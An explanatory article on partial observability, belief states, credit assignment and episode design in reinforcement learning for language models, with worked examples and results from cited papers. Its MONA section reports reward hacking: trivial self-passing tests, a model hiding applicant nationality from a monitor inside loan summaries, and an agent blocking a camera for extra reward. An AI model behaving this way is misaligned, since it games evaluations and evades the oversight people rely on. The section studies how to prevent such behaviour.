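# Partial Observability and State Representation in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

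## States, observations and what training rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and scoring. The system acts, a grader gives the result a numerical score, and an update makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers of chat assistants and coding agents apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, to make their answers more helpful or more often correct. The theory, which predates language models, starts from the question of what situation the system is acting in and how much of it the system sees. This question is easy to skip when the system is a chatbot.

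In chess, the position is the whole situation, and a chess program observes all of it. A language model receives only text. The person who wrote the text has a purpose and may have described it badly. The model works on files or servers that it has only partly inspected, and the grader applies standards that may not be in the text. All of these affect the reward during training, even when the model can't observe them.

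### From states to beliefs

The basic formal object is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). A state is everything about a situation that, together with the next action, fixes the chances of what happens next and the reward. Given the current state, then, earlier states add nothing (the Markov property). A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, the stretch of interaction over which training adds rewards up, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

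G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1. The return is then a plain sum of rewards, and often there is only one reward, given at the end.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the decision-maker sees the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption and adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The running example in Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same.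 Some randomness helps a little because it lets the robot break out of loops, but memory helps far more.

The thing to remember is a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history, where the history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

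The sum gives the probability that the robot moved to s′, counting every state it could have come from. The factor in front weights this by how likely the observation is in s′, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. The action "east" succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot west; a move into a wall leaves it in place. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, but before it observes anything, the probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It does not see the goal, so the probability of cell 3 becomes 0, and rescaling the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot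 is now fairly sure that it is in the last cell, although it has observed only that it is not at the goal.

A belief state of this kind is a sufficient statistic for the history: once the robot has it, no further detail about the past would improve its decisions. It is therefore possible to treat the belief itself as the state of a new, fully observed MDP, with the reward

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

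If the robot's belief comes from a correct model of the world, it matches the true frequencies, so ρ is the real expected reward and the robot can't increase it just by believing it is somewhere good. The framework also treats acting on the world and acting to learn about it the same way. For example, stopping to ask for directions takes time but makes the robot's belief more precise.

### From tracked beliefs to transcripts

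Karl Johan Åström described the general framework of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in 1965, and operations researchers developed it before Kaelbling and her co-authors brought it to artificial intelligence. It was useful for spoken dialogue systems because speech recognition was unreliable. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports that recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in public places and cars, so a telephone booking system's record of what the caller had said could easily be wrong. Jason Williams and Steve Young set out the POMDP treatment of this problem in 2007. Their hidden state consisted of the user's goal, what the user had actually said in the latest turn, and the relevant history of the dialogue. After each turn, the system updated a probability distribution over all three and chose its reply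 using the whole distribution instead of only the most likely reading.

This approach let the system recover from errors without a special script. If a caller repeated something and the right words kept appearing in the recogniser's list of guesses, the probability of that reading rose. If the caller objected, probability moved to another reading. However, the exact update was impractical because even a moderately sized system had, by Young and colleagues' estimate, more than 10¹⁰ each of states, actions and observations. Engineers grouped similar goals together and pruned the unlikely ones, or treated attributes such as the type of food and the part of town as nearly independent. They also had to list in advance what a caller could want.

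Chat models removed the need for the list, and the explicit belief was dropped along with it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard setup, in which a prompt from a dataset is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after a learned reward model returns one score. The answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so this is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one observation, one action and one reward. Many implementations instead treat each token as a separate action and the text so far as the state. Either way, the transcript serves as the state. It represents the text exactly, but the formalism no longer includes the user's goal.

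In principle, a policy that reads the whole history can do whatever a policy with an explicit belief can do, because the belief is a function of the history. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, offer some support from synthetic POMDPs. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on histories paired with optimal or near-optimal actions, and it came substantially closer to optimal play than models that had only examples in the prompt. But their training data contained a good action for every step, whereas reinforcement learning supplies only a score, so what a model learns to infer from the transcript depends on what the score rewards.

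### How the update works

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient. The model produces rollouts, which are episodes generated for training, and each one receives a reward. For each rollout the algorithm computes the change in the model's parameters that would make its tokens more likely, then takes a step in that direction in proportion to how good the rollout was:

∇J = E( Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) )

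Here J is the expected return and Ψₜ measures how good the chosen action was. Usually Ψₜ is the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model would have received anyway. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. Lambert's *Lecture 3* derives the formula and shows that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the chosen action. Some algorithms train a second model, the critic, to provide the baseline.

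Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers receive rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the advantages Â are +1.39, −1.39, +0.28 and −0.28. Every token of the first answer becomes more likely and every token of the second less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy. An optional penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, with weight β, keeps the policy close to that model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations leave this penalty out.

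### Training on the average hidden state

Now let c be the context, the text that conditions the model's next output, and let s be the state behind it, including everything the model cannot see. The training data pairs contexts with states at some frequency P(s | c). In a one-step episode the expected reward is

J(π) = Σ꜀ P(c) Σₛ P(s | c) Σₐ π(a | c) R(s, a)

The policy term π(a | c) contains no s, because the model never receives s. That allows the sum over s to move inside:

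J(π) = Σ꜀ P(c) Σₐ π(a | c) R̄(c, a), where R̄(c, a) = Σₛ P(s | c) R(s, a)

J depends on the hidden states only through R̄, the average reward over those states. For each context, J is the mean of the R̄ values weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the action with the largest R̄. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the action a that maximises Σₛ P(s | c) R(s, a). This matches the gradient, which raises an action's probability when its R̄ is above the policy's current average for that context and lowers it when its R̄ is below.

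R̄ has the same form as the belief reward ρ in the robot problem. The robot computes its belief from a model of the world, but nobody computes P(s | c) for a chat model. Instead, the training data determines it implicitly, through who wrote the prompts and whose standards the grader applied. In episodes of several steps, the same argument holds with the expected return from the current step onward in place of R(s, a). P(s | c) then also depends on the policy, because the policy's earlier actions help determine which contexts it reaches.

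Suppose a user asks a model to "fix the date format" in a file. In the training data, 70% of the users who send this request want the day first and 30% want the month first. A right guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. R̄ is therefore 0.7 for day-first and 0.3 for month-first, so the best policy always picks day-first and earns 0.7. A policy that picked each format as often as users want it would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The reward therefore discourages the model from varying its answers, and sampling it a hundred times would not reveal that 30% of users want the month first. The policy also doesn't adjust by itself to a new population, so it would earn only 0.1 if 90% of users wanted the month first.

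Clues in the context change this. Suppose dollar prices appear in the files of 60% of month-first users and 10% of day-first users. Then 72% of the files with dollar prices belong to month-first users, and 84% of the rest belong to day-first users. The best policy puts the month first when the file has dollar prices and the day first otherwise, which earns 0.81. It still gives the wrong format to month-first users whose files have no dollar prices and to day-first users whose files do. A weaker clue that lowered the probability of a day-first user from 70% to only 60% would not change the policy, because day-first would still be the better guess. So the trained model treats the two kinds of user differently only when the clues in the text are strong enough to change which answer scores best.

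The KL penalty softens the result without changing its direction. The optimal policy becomes proportional to π_ref(a | c) · exp(R̄(c, a)/β). If the reference model uses the two formats equally often, β = 0.1 gives day-first 98% of the time and β = 1 gives it 60% of the time. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation σ of the rewards within a group amounts to using a penalty of weight βσ, so the pull towards the reference model weakens as those rewards become more alike.

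### When the average is a different average

The derivation assumes that the update uses unmodified rewards and that the grader reports them on a common scale, but neither is guaranteed. If a right guess in the example is instead worth 3 to a month-first user and still 1 to a day-first user, R̄ is 0.7 for day-first and 0.9 for month-first. The model should then switch to month-first, but under GRPO it may not. If one user's standard applies to all the answers in a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor of 3. Each month-first group then affects the update exactly as much as each day-first group, and because there are fewer month-first groups, the model still learns day-first. If the grader instead draws a new user for every answer, a large group has one common divisor for both kinds of user, so the update again favours the answer with the higher R̄. *Personalized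 Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies the same tendency of group normalisation to favour majority preferences.

Preference data introduce a second distortion before the policy update starts. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when that choice depends on hidden context, meaning information the reward model does not receive. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers the mean over the hidden context, as in the formula for R̄. The standard method for fitting comparisons instead ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one, so the ranking does not reflect how strongly people feel.

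Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants, 80% of them from high-income families, that could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the mention is worth +10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one (invented numbers), its mean value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the assistant should mention the grant. But the mention loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it below leaving the grant out, and reinforcement learning then optimises that score. The ranking by mean value and the ranking learned from comparisons agree when the hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every answer. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons alone.

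The effect also appears in real data. In one public dataset, people judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model is not given the criterion used for each pair. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, a reward model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. Training on the helpfulness half gave 52.4%, and training on both gave 25.1%. A variant that predicts a spread of scores for each answer and ranks by the low end reduced the combined figure to 13.4%. It did not need the missing labels, because disagreement in the data was enough to show that a hidden factor affected the judgments.

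### Missing information and information in the wrong form

A model may give a month-first user the wrong date format for either of two reasons, and the transcripts can look much the same. The context may contain nothing that indicates which format the user wants. In that case, the highest possible average reward is 0.7, and neither a larger model nor more training will beat it. Or a log that the user pasted forty pages earlier may contain the date 03/25/2024, which can only be month-first. In that case, the highest possible average is close to 1, and a model that gets 0.7 has failed to use the evidence in the log. The averaging result describes the best any policy could do with a given context, but it does not guarantee that training will find that policy.

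A summary computed from the context cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the context does. Rewriting the context therefore helps only with poor state representation, while partial observability requires a new observation. People often confuse the two problems because the usual remedy for both is to "give the model better context".

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) isolates the second problem in a toy task. A combination lock has ten positions and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the player forward, and the wrong one sends the player back to the start. A small neural network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. Another network, which received the list of its own past actions instead, had still not reached the goal after 800,000.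 The past actions determine the position exactly, but the number of possible lists doubles with every action, while the number of positions stays at ten. The position is a Markov state, a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to future transitions and rewards, and the second network would have had to discover it unaided. Language models, unlike these small networks, are already quite skilled at reading sequences, so the size of the gap should not carry over directly to them.

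*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies the same conversion to language models that play puzzle games by putting the current board in each prompt in place of the moves and reasoning that led to it. In Sudoku, this changes only the form of the input, because the starting position and the moves already determine the grid. Minesweeper has both problems. Showing the current board saves the model from reconstructing which cells are open, but it can't settle where the mines are when the visible numbers fit two arrangements equally well. In that case, the best policy is again to guess based on the odds.

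## Deciding what counts as one step and one episode

In the date-format example, the model gives one answer and receives one reward. In practice, a model produces an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and a task may involve many exchanges with a user or a program. A training team therefore has to decide how much text counts as one action and where the episode ends. The size of an action affects how precisely training can assign credit, but the end of the episode usually matters more because it determines which consequences the reward can include.

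### Three ways to divide the same text

The smallest possible action is a single token. Let x be the prompt and yₜ the t-th token of the answer. *From r to Q* (2024) defines this version as a tuple of five parts:

(S, A, f, r, ρ₀), with sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), aₜ = yₜ and f(sₜ, aₜ) = (x, y₁, …, yₜ)

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of prompts, and f gives the next state by appending the chosen token to the current state. Transitions are deterministic because the state contains only the prompt and the model's own text. For example, a model that chooses "is" after "The color of the sky" always arrives at "The color of the sky is" (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). The reward r is usually 0 for every token except the last, which receives the score R(x, y) for the whole answer y.

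The response formulation is the contextual bandit, with the whole answer as one action and no transition function:

(X, Y, R, ρ₀), with x drawn from ρ₀, y drawn from π(y | x) and reward R(x, y)

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the set of actions Y includes 10²⁵⁰⁰ answers of 500 tokens. The model generates its answer one token at a time.

In conversations and tool use, a third option is to treat each turn as an action. *Turn-PPO* (2025) defines the state as the full interaction so far, including the latest query, and the action as the model's whole response to it. If aₖ is the k-th response and oₖ is what the user or tool sends back, the tuple is

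(S, A, P, r, ρ₀), with sₖ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ₋₁, oₖ₋₁) and sₖ₊₁ = (sₖ, aₖ, oₖ), where oₖ is drawn from P(o | sₖ, aₖ)

The user's reply is now part of the transition, and the model doesn't control it. A user who wants the month first will answer a question differently from one who wants the day first, even if their conversations have been identical until then. P therefore averages over the hidden states that fit the transcript, just as R̄ averages their rewards.

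### Why the token version behaves like a bandit

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose that the only reward R arrives at the end, that there is no discounting, and that the baseline b depends only on the prompt. Every token then has the same advantage, R − b, and the token updates add up to

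Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

The right-hand side is the bandit update for the whole answer, so treating each token as a decision has changed the notation but not the training. *Back to Basics* (2024) concludes that training on human feedback doesn't require modeling partial answers. Describing the problem as partially observable doesn't change the training by itself either. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) writes the same training as a POMDP in which the observation is the sequence of tokens so far, and still arrives at a contextual bandit, because no further action follows the answer.

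### The argument of "RL in Name Only?"

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) takes this reduction further and argues that GRPO, as developers commonly apply it to language models, amounts to a form of supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given texts). The argument depends on two features of the token formulation: the state consists only of the prompt and the actions taken so far, and the final reward is spread evenly over all tokens.

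The derivation starts from the GRPO objective and simplifies it in four steps.

1. Drop the KL penalty, on the grounds that it has little effect on performance.
2. Assume that the clipping rule is inactive, meaning that the new policy is still close to the one that generated the answers.
3. Take the advantage out of the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token of an answer.
4. Assume that a program marks each answer right or wrong, and separate the two kinds.

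What remains makes the tokens in right answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable. If a share p of the group is right, each right answer has the weight √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). With two right answers out of eight, these are +1.73 and −0.58. Filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning does almost the same thing by sampling answers from the current model, checking them, and training on the results. In the version that Samineni and colleagues compare most closely with GRPO, right and wrong answers have equal weights of opposite sign.

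They tested the claim on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in some of their runs.

| Model | Task | GRPO | Filtered, right and wrong answers | Filtered, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
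| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | not tested |

The match is close on GSM8K but less consistent on Countdown, where the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did 5.5 points worse with the filtered method and almost 18 points worse when trained on right answers alone. GRPO's weights, which favour right answers when they are rare, may matter more on Countdown.

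The argument also depends heavily on the word "supervised". A method that samples from the current model, raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones is itself a policy gradient, with rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. The equivalence could therefore equally be read as showing that this fine-tuning is supervised in name only. The more useful finding is that GRPO doesn't distinguish decisive tokens from irrelevant ones within an answer. Samineni and colleagues also suggest that such training may only refine abilities the model already has, but this doesn't follow from the algebra. Each round samples from the model that the previous round changed, so answers that were once extremely rare can become common.

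Samineni and colleagues base their prediction about length on a separate detail of the original GRPO objective, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.0025 if it has 400. Each token is therefore penalized less in long wrong answers and rewarded more in short right ones. In the Countdown runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, both under GRPO and under filtered training that included wrong answers. Training on right answers alone kept the length roughly steady. This supports their view that longer outputs needn't be a sign of better reasoning, although right answers also grew slightly under GRPO, when by this argument they should have shrunk.

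The bias, however, comes from dividing by length, not from the choice of state or action. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses an objective that instead divides by the total number of tokens in the whole group, which removes this bias even though every token in an answer still shares one advantage.

### When the assumptions fail

With tool calls, the state includes the tools' results as well as the model's own actions. The model may run the same search in two rollouts and receive different pages, so the same tokens can lead to success in one and failure in the other. A good policy must choose its next action based on the result, which a single answer written in advance cannot do.

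Even so, many training setups keep the even split. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the common practice as treating an entire tool-use trajectory as one action. The update still points in the right direction on average, because the tool's behaviour doesn't depend on the model's parameters and so drops out of the gradient, but it is noisier. If a model makes an excellent search in its first turn and ruins the task in its fifth, training discourages the search along with the mistake.

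The unit of counting also affects the baseline. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* studies a version of GRPO that copies each rollout's reward to all of its turns before computing the mean. With one successful rollout of two turns and one failed rollout of eight, counting by rollout gives a mean reward of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. Counting by turn gives a mean of 0.2 and advantages of +2 and −0.5, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

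A critic breaks the even split. It estimates V(s), the reward still to come from state s, and the algorithm then measures how each step changed that estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic puts the chance of success at 0.5 before the search, 0.8 after it and 0.2 after the later mistake, and the task then fails. The estimate changes by +0.3, then −0.6, then −0.2 at the failure. An algorithm that uses these changes directly encourages the search and discourages the mistake, whereas giving every step equal credit assigns −0.5 to each. In practice, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm with a critic, blends each change with later ones. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* that relying on the critic can reduce noise, but that its errors can then bias the update.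 *Turn-PPO* trains a critic that makes one estimate per turn instead of one per token.

In Samineni and colleagues' experiments, the largest model solved 91.8% of GSM8K problems when trained with PPO and 92.1% when trained with GRPO. This is weak evidence against critics in general, because a critic has little opportunity to help when the task is a short answer to one question.

The even split also fails when individual steps have their own rewards, because a step should receive credit only for rewards that come after it. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) note in *ShiQ* that bandit methods cannot use such rewards even when they are available. If the step rewards add up to the old final reward, the best policy stays the same and learning becomes easier. If they add credit for something extra, such as a tool call that runs without an error message, the objective changes and the model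 may learn to make pointless calls that run without errors.

### Separating the system's state from the model's input

The turn formulation above still uses the transcript as the state. Agents often don't work that way. An agent is a program that calls a language model one or more times, and the program decides what text to include in each call. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Lightning*, give a formulation for this case:

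(S, O, A, P, R)

A state in S is a snapshot of the running program, including the values of its variables. An observation in O is the input to the current model call, and an action in A is the complete output of that call. P describes how the snapshot changes, and R gives the rewards.

Their example is an agent that answers questions by searching documents. Its snapshot has four main variables: the user's question, a search query, the retrieved passages and the final answer. In the first call, the model receives only the question and writes the query. The search tool receives only the query. In the second call, the model receives the question and the passages, and writes the answer. A single transcript would hide these differences by suggesting that every component had access to everything before it.

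For training, Agent Lightning stores each call as a separate record of input, output and reward, so the developer can put a summary or a filled-in template in the input without reconstructing one continuous conversation. Luo and colleagues report steady improvement on database queries, document search and mathematics with a calculator. But their current method copies the episode's final reward to every call, so a good search query still gets a low reward when the answer is bad. Separating state from observation shows the developer what information was available to the model at each call, but not which call caused the failure.

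The snapshot contains the user's question and the retrieved passages, but it isn't the full MDP state either, because it doesn't include what the user meant or whether the passages are true.

### Where the episode ends

As a third option, the model in the date-format example could ask which format the user wants. Asking lowers the reward by 0.1 to account for the user's time, but the answer guarantees the right format. As before, 70% of users want the day first, so guessing earns an average of 0.7.

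If the episode ends after the model's first reply, asking a question earns 0 because it doesn't fix the file. If the episode continues until the file is finished, asking earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Moving the end of the episode therefore changes asking from the worst option to the best, even though the users, the model and the preferences stay the same.

This difference changes the GRPO update. Suppose that in a group of eight first replies to the same user, four guess day-first, two guess month-first and two ask a question. Averaged over both kinds of user, the advantage of asking is −0.87 if the episode ends after the first reply and +0.56 if it continues. Short episodes therefore train the model to stop asking. The training logs won't show the lost reward, because the average reward rises as the questions disappear and the logs contain no second turns in which a question could have led to a higher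 reward. A team would have to run complete conversations to notice the problem.

With the longer episode, asking is worthwhile whenever the model's best guess is less than 90% likely to be right. The model therefore gains by asking about both the files with dollar prices, where its best guess is right 72% of the time, and those without, where it is right 84% of the time. For the file whose log contains 03/25/2024, asking would lose 0.1 for no benefit.

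Discounting can unintentionally have the same effect as a short episode boundary. If reward in the second turn counts for only 0.8 of its value, asking earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and loses its advantage over guessing. The effect also depends on what counts as a step. Even with a discount of 0.995, guessing earns more than asking if the discount applies to every token and the question delays the result by 50 tokens, because the reward is then multiplied by 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.78. Yang and colleagues suggest a discount below 1 as a simple way to keep answers short, but in a conversation it would also discourage the model from gathering information.

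Longer episodes also have drawbacks. Someone or something has to supply the user's replies, a problem that arises in training models to ask questions. The final reward also becomes a noisier measure of any one decision. An easier alternative is to keep the one-turn episode but have the grader estimate the question's likely value and immediately give it a reward of 0.9. This replaces the question's actual consequences with a forecast, which some researchers recommend for safety reasons.

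### Shortening the horizon on purpose

An episode that includes later consequences rewards the model for influencing them, by good means or bad. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want. It becomes harder to detect when it takes several steps, each of which looks acceptable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such plans. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each action is trained to maximise:

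Ordinary training: r(sᵢ, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(sᵢ, a) + approval(sᵢ, a)

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what happens. The agent can still follow long-term plans, but only ones that the overseer understands and expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

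The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The two methods used the same rewards for the same steps and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence the writing of the tests.

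In the second environment, the model received a loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training achieved scores that should have been impossible without the nationality, although a monitor almost never found any mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, performance dropped sharply. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. In effect, it used the first step to write the second step's observation and hid information about nationality in it. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made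 little difference to its performance.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, and that this affected what it tried during training. So the model may not have been responding to the monitor when it hid nationality this way, but the later reward still made doing so useful.

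The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second reward. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera, while MONA agents did not. Agents could still behave well at some horizon when the approval signal was noisy, but more noise required a longer horizon.

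The source of the approval was critical. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the episode, and the resulting reward was used as the approval for the first step. The hidden coding returned, because the first step could now earn approval by influencing the frozen copy. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward, leading the overseer to approve a summary without understanding why it works.

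MONA gives up some performance almost by definition, since it doesn't maximise the total reward. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers first thought it was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have approved it. The date-format example has the same problem on a small scale. With one-step training, asking a question earns the overseer's approval minus 0.1, so an overseer who values the expected answer at less than 0.8 will train the model to guess. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

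Step size also matters because MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as writing code that simply returns the expected test results. A step should therefore be small enough for the overseer to evaluate properly. Extending the horizon to several steps recovers some performance, but in Camera Dropbox it also made the agent more likely to find the hack.

A later test leaves open whether MONA works in practice when approval is learned and imperfect. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released for a neural network trained with PPO. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and perfect approval, it never did, and it showed the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple learned classifiers. The best run showed no hacking but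 produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that fails at most of what it tries has little opportunity to hack the reward. Heath acknowledges that longer training could restore the intended behaviour or bring back the hacking.

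## Giving the model the full history or a computed state

After deciding where steps and episodes end, a training team has to choose what text the model receives before each step. Most teams give it the full history. A program could instead compute the current state and show the model only that, for example a file's current contents without the edits that produced them. In the combination lock, a small network learned when given its current position but not when given a list of its past actions. Results from language models also favour the computed state, but they depend on what the model may write before it acts and on whether anything in the task is hidden.

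### Three inputs for the same puzzles

After the lock, Yuan and Xie trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on three kinds of puzzle. In Sudoku, the player fills in missing numbers. Futoshiki is similar but has a smaller grid and "greater than" signs between some of the cells. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck. The model chose one move at a time and received a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. Yuan and Xie compared three inputs:

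- **Actions only:** the starting board and the list of moves since then.
- **States and actions:** every earlier board and move, followed by the current board.
- **Current state only:** the current board.

Each model first learned the rules and the output format from a few thousand examples, then trained with GRPO in groups of eight. During training, the real puzzle program supplied the boards. At test time, a separate language model predicted each new board from the previous board and the chosen move.

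The table shows results on 100 test puzzles of each kind after reinforcement learning, with 128 attempts at each puzzle. The first number in each cell is the average success rate in percent (Avg@128), and the second is the percentage of puzzles that the model solved at least once (Pass@128). The harder puzzles needed more moves than any in training: 10 blanks instead of 6 in Sudoku, 12 to 14 moves instead of 6 to 10 in Sokoban, and 12 to 14 blanks instead of 8 to 10 in Futoshiki.

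| Model and input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki | Harder Sudoku | Harder Sokoban | Harder Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, actions only | 93.5 / 97 | 2.3 / 4 | 0.1 / 7 | 69.2 / 82 | 0.0 / 0 | 0.0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, states and actions | 91.1 / 96 | 57.4 / 67 | 44.4 / 55 | 71.2 / 82 | 30.2 / 34 | 16.9 / 21 |
| Qwen3-4B, current state only | 97.1 / 98 | 76.1 / 81 | 75.0 / 85 | 77.8 / 82 | 31.6 / 37 | 42.6 / 53 |
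| Qwen2.5-3B, actions only | 0.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 1 | 61.3 / 84 | 0.0 / 0 | 0.0 / 0 | 24.9 / 56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, states and actions | 83.0 / 90 | 43.6 / 50 | 67.4 / 94 | 57.1 / 69 | 20.4 / 23 | 25.2 / 75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current state only | 86.0 / 94 | 89.7 / 93 | 79.8 / 96 | 56.4 / 68 | 66.9 / 72 | 28.3 / 67 |

The current board alone gave the highest average in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Most of the improvement over the action list came from showing the boards, but removing the old boards usually helped further. The exceptions were on the harder puzzles, where Qwen2.5-3B solved more of the Futoshiki puzzles at least once when it also received the history.

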